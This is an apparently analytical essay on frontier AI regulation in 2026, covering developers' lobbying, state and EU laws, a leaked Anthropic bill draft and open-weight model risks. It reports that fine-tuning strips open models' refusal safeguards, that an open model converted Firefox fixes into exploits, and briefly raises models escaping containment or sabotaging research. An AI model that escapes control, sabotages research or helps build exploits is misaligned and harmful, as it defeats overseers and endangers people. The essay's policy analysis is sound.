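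Influence is easier to detect in the details of what companies promise or publish. Shared fear might lead two companies to want outside scrutiny, but it does not explain why Altman promised "employee-like" access so soon after Amodei did. Similarly, government requests explain why a dozen companies published frameworks, but Anthropic's example better explains why so many used capability thresholds. OpenAI has influenced Anthropic too. According to Parekh, Amodei has credited OpenAI for its perplexity yardstick.

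How much a safeguard burdens developers also affects whether competitors copy it. Almost all competitors copied the framework, which took little effort. OpenAI partly copied embedded evaluators, which are intrusive. Nobody has yet copied the waiting period, which slows research directly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepts that a greater focus on safety will have downsides, so OpenAI may yet adopt a waiting period. If OpenAI or Google did so in the next few months, without a new accident or a government demand, that would be much stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence than anything so far.

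## What developers have asked lawmakers for, and what they have spent

Competitors have mostly followed Anthropic's example where doing so required little sacrifice, so what developers ask legislators to write into law matters a great deal. A company can praise regulation in general and still object to every bill that would regulate it, so letters to legislators, draft texts and lawsuits, which deal with particular clauses, are better evidence of what it is asking for than speeches and essays.

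### OpenAI and the licence it stopped asking for

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI had also asked the Trump administration to exempt developers from state AI laws if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI again called for audits and compulsory testing but left out licensing.

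OpenAI may have changed its mind for good reasons. Chinese developers were much closer behind in 2025 than in 2023, which made delay look riskier. But OpenAI's requests also matched what the government at the time was likely to want, and it gave up nothing by asking for a licence requirement in 2023, when Congress was nowhere near creating one.

### Lobbying in Europe

OpenAI was asking for lighter treatment in Brussels at around the time Altman was asking for licensing of AI systems in Washington. TIME magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had told European officials the year before that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, the category that carried the AI Act's heaviest duties. In May 2023 Altman also said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took the remark back within days. He wanted licences for systems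 far more capable than GPT-3, which makes the two positions less contradictory. They still show that OpenAI was more relaxed about rules for future models than about rules for the ones it was selling.

In Europe, Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha lobbied for lighter rules, arguing that heavy ones would stop European companies from catching up with American ones. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing legal duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. The final Act kept binding duties and reserved the stricter ones for models with systemic risk. Two months after that compromise, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed politicians who had heard Mistral described as Europe's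 independent alternative.

The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it, though Google warned that the rules could slow down AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. It must still comply with the Act and demonstrate this in some other way. The big Chinese developers were not on the Commission's first list of signatories.

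### California's two bills

Accounts conflict about Anthropic's position on SB 1047 because it changed over the summer of 2024 and never became a plain yes or no. The company's letters are clearer than these accounts, and the first, in July, offered support if legislators amended the bill. SB 1047 would then have created a new state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general sue a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted to drop the agency, largely confine lawsuits to cases where a catastrophe had happened, and make a company's liability depend partly on the quality of its safety plan. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so companies should be free to experiment and be held liable if they got it wrong.

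In mid-August legislators removed the agency from the bill and allowed the attorney general to sue before harm occurred only if the danger was imminent. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. He did not ask Newsom to sign it. Anthropic therefore helped weaken the bill but ended up more favourable to it than most of its competitors were.

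OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter on the same day as Amodei's, saying that rules on frontier models belonged at the federal level and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading developers supported it.

The same divisions reappeared, less sharply, over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI had written to Newsom without mentioning the bill, suggesting that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared OpenAI most of the extra work. In its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had campaigned for SB 53, for his communications about the bill. Calvin called this intimidation.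 OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics.

### Attempts to stop the states

When Congress debated a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in 2025, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to adopt it. Anthropic publicly opposed the freeze.

| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | Ten-year freeze (2025) | EU code of practice (2025) |
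|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then thought benefits probably outweighed costs | Opposed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Had asked for relief from state laws | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Reportedly lobbied for it | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Reportedly lobbied for it | Refused |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No prominent public position | Signed one chapter |

After the Senate rejected the freeze, the administration tried other routes. An executive order in December 2025 told the Commerce Department to pressure states by withholding some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund, but the effort stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for broad preemption with a "light-touch" federal approach, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration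 Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026).

A developer's lawsuit achieved more than either. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, a law on discrimination by automated systems. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days after that. Colorado's legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. A count of xAI's lobbying would not include any of this. The lawsuit seems inconsistent with Musk's support for SB 1047, although that bill addressed catastrophic risks rather than discrimination.

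### The draft that leaked in October

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page draft does not name Anthropic, but Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed that it was the company's. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, found it unfinished, with an empty findings section, three possible titles, and penalties still in brackets.

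The obvious comparison is with Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which legislators could already have passed.

| Clause | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Size test for the heaviest duties | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | $500 million in revenue |
| Evaluators | Commerce Department licenses them and can revoke the licence | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
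| Who can suspend a model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| First suspension | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| Size of catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The same |
| State laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Overridden | Overridden |
| Later changes | Commerce must review its rules on safety frameworks every year | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or safe models |

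Both bills rely on outside organisations to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Under Anthropic's draft, these organisations would grade models every 180 days. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Companies commonly pay their own auditors, and the FRONTIER Act does not publicly fund its yearly compliance audits either. The important difference between the bills is licensing. Hashim reports that Bullock expects unlicensed evaluators to compete to be lenient, as he fears the Illinois auditors will.

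By contrast, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires an evaluator applying for a licence to show that it is independent of the AI industry and to submit its test methods for approval. An evaluator loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act. This gives evaluators a reason to report problems. An evaluator can also lose its licence if technical progress makes its methods obsolete.

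The standard these evaluators would apply is less impressive. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $30 billion in benefits but would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so the model would pass. The standard could therefore allow a very useful model to carry a risk that most people would consider outrageous.

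Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Lori Trahan's office says the first order could take effect without notice if the danger left no time for notice. The developer could then demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the federal courts. A longer order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

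Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to petition a court before a model could be suspended. It would have to prove the danger itself, separately from any evaluator's conclusions, and the judge would owe no deference to either Commerce or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use, which judges normally weigh when someone asks for an urgent order.

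Suppose an evaluator finds that a model already on sale can help an amateur design a pathogen. Both bills give the evaluator 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary take the model offline the day the report arrived, and the developer would argue its case afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available while officials prepared a petition and a judge reviewed it.

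There is a serious case for involving a court. In June the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline without one, and a government that can stop a model can also threaten a company for political reasons. But the FRONTIER Act addresses this danger too, by requiring officials to justify an order after issuing it and to state the conditions for lifting it. It also makes this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The draft has a similar restriction on other agencies, which was one of the points critics raised against it.

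Critics also attacked the draft's threshold for a catastrophe, 50 casualties or $1 billion, but Anthropic was no weaker than its rivals on this point. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, and both follow the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, had already noted that the definition of catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act's predecessor largely matched the states'. The FRONTIER Act's threshold applies to foreseeable risk, so officials would not have to wait for 50 people to be hurt. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, they could argue that the next one might be catastrophic, but they would still have to show that the danger was imminent before suspending the model.

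The two texts would override roughly the same state rules and leave in place those on subjects such as child safety. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Hashim adds that stronger state laws were on the way, so overriding state laws would mean losing more.

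**Later changes.** Anthropic had recommended in June that an agency review the scope of federal rules every year. On Hashim's reading, its October draft left Commerce unable to set standards for evaluators, so only a new act of Congress could strengthen them. The FRONTIER Act is more flexible, but officials may only raise its computing and size thresholds, not lower them. If better methods cut the computing needed to build a dangerous model from 2 × 10^26 operations to 2 × 10^25, the FRONTIER Act would no longer cover the model, but Anthropic's draft would.

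Anthropic's draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in several places, including its lower threshold. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on companies' security, and with ways of handling automated AI research and models that escape containment. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had themselves noticed that their bill lacked language on containment. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add it because of the Hugging Face incident. A bill that combined the FRONTIER Act's licensing and emergency orders with these parts of Anthropic's draft would be stricter than either.

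### Anthropic's reply

The criticism came mostly from people who usually agree with Anthropic. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as "on the defensive". Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry", and Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its stated fears.

Cimino answered within days, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said the draft's omissions were partly due to Amodei's ideas about pacing being too new. He promised to rewrite the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the casualty threshold. He conceded less on blocking, saying that the power should be usable when needed but is substantial enough to need protection against abuse. He compared it with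 the urgent measures available for workplace and chemical hazards.

Mowshowitz replied that those hazards are ordinary, while a frontier model could do irreversible damage, so officials should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later. American workplace inspectors do need a court order to close a site, so the workplace comparison is fair, but it doesn't hold for every regulator. Mine inspectors can order miners out of a dangerous mine immediately, and aviation officials can ground an aircraft by emergency order. In June, Anthropic had itself chosen aviation as the example to follow.

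The draft also resembles Anthropic's 2024 request that California limit the state's power to act before a catastrophe, a view the June essay had seemed to abandon. The administrative process Amodei asked for in November is closer to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders than to a petition in court. Anthropic may therefore have changed its position again, though Amodei was describing a principle, which is easier to write than legislative text.

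Cimino's explanation that the draft was only a starting point is plausible, and companies do revise their proposals. But a starting point influences where negotiations end. Offices that receive a weaker text from the developer best known for safety can point to it when anyone asks for a stronger one.

### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Subramanyam hoped that a committee would amend and vote on it in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the summer's AI bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. If the Act has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under Democratic leadership.

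No leading developer's published plan matches the bill, though several share parts of it. OpenAI opposes a government veto, which conflicts with the bill's emergency orders. Neither Zuckerberg's checkpoints nor Hassabis's reviews would let officials stop a release, at least while they are voluntary. Anthropic's June framework and Amodei's November principles come closest, which makes the October draft harder to explain. If Anthropic wanted a federal power to block models quickly, it could have endorsed the bill that already contained one and asked for amendments on containment and security.

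### Lobbying totals

American companies must report each quarter what they spend lobbying the federal government. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives the totals for April to June 2026.

| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Oracle | $2.00 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
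| OpenAI | $1.20 million |

Anthropic's spending rose by 26% in three months and more than doubled in a year, while OpenAI's nearly doubled. Both have grown even more since 2023, when OpenAI spent about $260,000 and Anthropic about $280,000 in the whole year. But seven of the largest technology companies, including Meta and Nvidia, together spent $21.25 million in the same quarter, nearly seven times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

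These totals are weak evidence of how the companies lobbied on safety rules. Both companies told Congress they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and military purchasing, and much of that is ordinary business. In a filing, a company names the bills it discussed but does not have to say which side it took. Filings also leave out advertising, grants to think tanks and most of a chief executive's own conversations with politicians. Anthropic's $1.97 million total would be the same whether it had asked for stricter rules, military contracts or favourable copyright law.

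### Election money

Far more money goes into politics than the lobbying reports show. Anthropic gave Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). At its second-quarter federal lobbying rate, the company would take about five years to spend $40 million.

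Two former members of Congress founded Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes strict rules. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.) Public First Action supports two political committees of its own, which Reuters found had backed candidates including Republicans Pete Ricketts and Kevin Hern and Democrat Brian Poindexter.

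Anthropic says the July gift "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", but the group can spend it on lobbying and issue advertisements. The restriction may matter less than it appears to, because $20 million for those purposes leaves other donors' money free for elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

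Leading the Future is much larger and says it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Brockman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm owns part of OpenAI. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations are not OpenAI's official position, but they make it harder for the company to present itself as supporting firm rules. Meta has set up its own super PACs for state elections and had committed about $65 million to them by February 2026. Focusing on state races makes sense for a company that dislikes regulation, because states have passed most of it.

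The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act as a state assemblyman. By February it had spent more than $1 million against him, and a committee linked to Public First Action had begun a $450,000 campaign supporting him. The attacks focused on his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, and had little to do with AI. The race also drew several well-known candidates, including a grandson of John F. Kennedy. For both reasons, the June result could not measure what Manhattan's Democrats thought about regulating AI, whoever won.

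A group that Anthropic funds supported Bores, but he was among those who criticised the company's leaked draft in October.

In November the Democrats won control of Congress for many reasons, most of them unrelated to AI. Both Leading the Future and Public First Action had supported candidates from both parties. The Democrats' win may make some earlier donations less useful, such as the $25 million that Brockman and his wife gave to President Trump's super PAC in 2025, though Trump still appoints the officials who would enforce any new law.

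### What the spending can show

These sums are not a direct measure of influence, because companies often spend most when they expect to lose, and the two sides' spending may partly cancel out. Spending can also affect legislators in ways that don't show up in a vote. A legislator who saw Leading the Future attack Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. The cryptocurrency industry gave politicians a reason to take such threats seriously in 2024, when its super PAC spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost.

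Experiments offer firmer evidence about access. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, had a political group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the rest only that the attendees were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told to expect donors. Access lets a company explain its case, but the experiment did not test whether access changes votes.

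*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) is an early study of AI companies' influence on policy, based on interviews with 17 policy experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems legislators consider and how they describe them. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the companies' influence over academic research, and nine their control of information. The experts worried mainly about weak, absent or lopsided regulation, whereas Sacks complains that Anthropic wants too much regulation. The interviews record what the experts believed and do not measure how often companies got their way.

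Comparing successive versions of a bill comes closer to measuring a company's influence. In 2024, Anthropic asked California's legislators for specific changes to SB 1047, and several of them appeared in the bill within weeks. Other companies had made similar complaints, so Anthropic may not be solely responsible, but the link between its request and the changes is much clearer than any between a donation and a vote. The request also cost Anthropic almost nothing. Researchers could apply the same method to Congress if companies had to publish the draft language they send to legislators. Anthropic's draft became public only because someone leaked it.

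Older research suggests that how much a company spends matters less than whether it wants to change existing policy or keep it. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the richer side had little advantage on average, while existing policy usually survived. That favours anyone who wants no federal AI law. But a developer that wants relief from state laws needs Congress to act, which gives supporters of strict rules bargaining power. Cimino acknowledged that some members have deep reservations about passing any AI bill that leaves the states' powers untouched. Those members can get preemption only through a bill that enough colleagues will accept, and after the election more of those colleagues are Democrats.

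## Whether strict safeguards and open weights can coexist

Most of the rules developers have lobbied over assume that someone can still change a model or switch it off after its release. This is true of closed models, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, it is true only of the copies on the developer's own machines.

### What a developer gives up at release

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to deal with misuse as a closed developer can, by monitoring use, improving safeguards, controlling access or withdrawing the model.

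Users can also remove an open model's built-in safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make such safeguards permanent and found that attackers could consistently undo them with modest effort.

Some control over open models is still possible because most people rent access to the large ones from a hosting company, which can monitor its customers and ban some of them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers look to the firms that provide access. Controls at these firms could stop careless or poorly equipped criminals, but a government or a well-organised gang can run a model on its own hardware.

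An irreversible release does no damage if the model is harmless, so the case for restricting a release depends on how much danger it adds.

### How much risk an open release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the extra risk beyond what existing technology already allows. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their test in six steps:

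1. Specify the threat, including who might do what.
2. Assess the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the extra risk from releasing the weights.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to earlier research, they found too little evidence to measure the marginal risk of open models. They also found that researchers disagreed partly because their studies covered different steps of the framework. Researchers have since learned much more about cyberattacks than about biological weapons.

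**Cyberattacks.** Firefox's developers publish some security fixes in the browser's code before users receive them in an update. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn such fixes into working attacks. According to the group's *Open-weight models*, the model did so for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

The threat is a criminal who attacks people before they update their software. Skilled hackers could already do this, but an open model makes it cheap, and there is no company that might refuse the work or close the account. The main defence is to send out updates faster. Browser makers can do that, but hospitals and factories often run software that takes months to update. The largest uncertainty is how many criminals already wanted to do this but lacked the skill.

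The US government's testing body, CAISI, examined Z.ai's previous model in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing an attack without a stated bad purpose. The model was much less capable than the best closed models, scoring 21% on a test of building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary criminal could not have used them as freely as CAISI did.

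GLM-5.2 also helped Hugging Face defend itself against OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

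**Biological weapons.** The evidence is thin. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and someone with correct answers would still have much to do before they had a working weapon.

In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Less than a year later, open models had overtaken Opus 4 in general ability. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, compared with 143 for Opus 4. The index does not measure skill in biology, so Kimi K2.6 may give no more help with weapons than a textbook would. But anyone who thought Anthropic's precaution reasonable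 should want a model this capable to be tested for that skill before its developer publishes the weights.

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already download, has a weakness as a rule for a whole industry because small increases add up. Suppose an amateur has a 1% chance of carrying out some attack, and each of ten open releases adds one percentage point. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk, yet the chance has risen to 11%. A regulator can avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any AI, but the regulator would then restrict some models that add very little to what is already available.

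### How far open models trail closed ones

The comparison with closed models depends on how quickly open ones catch up. Recent estimates range from four to seven months.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
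| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

For its general estimate, Epoch AI found the open model with the highest score on its index for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open model, and averaged the time between the two dates across all the days. This method favors open models, because a model with a slightly lower score can count as having caught up. If an open model has to score strictly higher, the average gap is six months.

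AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. Breaking into one network completely required 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on the short tasks and from November on that network. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how models compare with one another than of how they would fare against a well-protected company. The open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at a network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

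The real gap may be larger than these figures suggest. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also don't release some of their strongest models. It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and a smaller one by July. Epoch AI's October estimate was longer, but it came from different tests.

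AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time" for defenders, and a required test before release can shorten it. Suppose a closed model with a new hacking ability comes out in January and an open model matches it in July. Defenders with access to the closed model have six months to find and repair the weaknesses it can exploit. If a law requires a two-month test before release, the closed model comes out in March. An open developer that works independently still finishes in July, so defenders have only four months. They keep the full six if security specialists can use the closed model during the test. They may also keep them if the open developer relies on distilling the closed model, because the open model would then be delayed too.

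Strict safeguards on a closed model therefore delay misuse more than they prevent it, and they are most useful if defenders use the delay well. Rules on internal testing, however, reduce the risk of losing control of a model whatever other developers publish, because a company's most advanced model could escape or sabotage the company's research months before anyone else has a comparable one.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

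The most promising way to make an open model safer is to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). They trained some on the full collection and others on a filtered version.

The filter worked in two stages. Software first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents passed this stage and needed no further review. A small language model then processed the flagged documents and selected which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection.

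The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version of the test, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

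The filtered models also held up when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text, as an honest company might do when adapting a model, also broke those safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

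O'Brien and colleagues are clear about several limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Adding one of the older safeguards helped with this, but no combination withstood retraining and supplied information together.
- Knowing facts related to weapons is only a proxy for being able to help make one.
- Training models on deliberately false biology, which the researchers had hoped would protect them further, did not work.

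The models were also tiny by current standards. A frontier model reasons much better and might work out some of what the filter removed. The heaviest retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a well-funded attacker could retrain a model far more heavily. The effect on legitimate science is also uncertain. The filtered models showed no loss in school and college biology, but that comparison excluded virology and medical genomics because they overlap with the material the filter was meant to remove.

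Filtering training data is better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking. A developer can remove most papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good programming assistant, but it can't easily filter out hacking skills without weakening that assistant, because they are largely the skills needed to write and repair software. In the Firefox case, the model learned where the weakness was from the published fix, and a model trained on filtered data can still use such information.

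### Which duties an open-weight developer can meet

Open release is compatible with some steps on the ladder of strength and makes others nearly meaningless.

**Disclosure** is no harder for an open-weight developer than for a closed one. An open-weight developer can publish a safety framework and a report with each model, though an honest report would describe what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards.

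**Incident reporting** works less well for open models. A developer can report a theft or an accident on its own servers, but it will usually learn about misuse of a downloaded copy from the news, if at all. The FRONTIER Act would also let the public report incidents to the government, which would help more with open models than a stricter deadline for developers.

**Third-party testing** is easier in one way for open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's cooperation. But a test after publication can only serve as a warning, so a test that could change the developer's decision to publish has to happen beforehand. It also has to be more demanding than the test of a closed model, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the built-in safeguards removed, and it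 describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The power to block a model works fully only before release, so a regulator that would let a developer release a closed model quickly and correct it later should require advance approval for a dangerous open one.

**Limits on pace** also have to apply before the developer publishes the weights. An open developer could copy Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research, but if it published the weights on the first day, its competitors could start using the model at once.

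A halt could stop a company from training its next model, but it would be hard to keep other people from improving the last one it had published unless governments also controlled the computing power they would need.

### How the laws treat open models

California's SB 53 treats open releases and paid services alike, except that a developer's safety framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights but not released ones, since securing weights that anyone can download would be pointless.

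The EU AI Act is more lenient towards some open models. If a developer publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence, it does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must give to regulators and to companies building on their models. It must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission could order a developer to recall such a model, but it has no practical way to recall copies from thousands of private computers.

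The code of practice under the Act uses a form of marginal-risk test. Developers that sign it need not apply its security measures to a model that is less capable than one people can already download. This spares companies from protecting capabilities that are already freely available, but one open release can lower the security requirements for every signatory's less capable models.

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption either. The U.S. House text lists releasing weights among the changes that can count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new public report even if the model were already sold as a closed service. An emergency order would cover versions that other people had modified and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. Hospitals and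 criminals who had independently downloaded the model could probably keep using it.

The bill is unclear about the moving baseline. It excludes risk from information that is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not excuse its model's answers by showing that a competitor's model gives them too. But for help with weapons, the bill counts only assistance that is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that help from a downloadable model is already publicly available.

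The computing threshold creates a larger gap. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, about a seventeenth of the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act and little more than half of the EU's lower threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which may have needed more than ten times as much computing. Newer open models may be larger, but a law based on computing power alone could miss an efficient open model while covering a closed one of similar ability.

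Other American proposals would deliberately leave out open models. A House bill on disclosure, H.R. 8094, exempts fully open-source models, according to LegisLetter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly do not yet cover open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. Leaving open models out of the reviews is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a review before release matters more for a model that nobody can withdraw.

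A mandatory review of weights could face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they are.

### When a law binds only American developers

Suppose Congress gives officials the power to block dangerous models, and an American company wants to publish the weights of a model that can find and exploit flaws in common business software. Closed developers' models gained this ability in January. In July, a Chinese company will publish a model that matches it, and American officials cannot stop that release.

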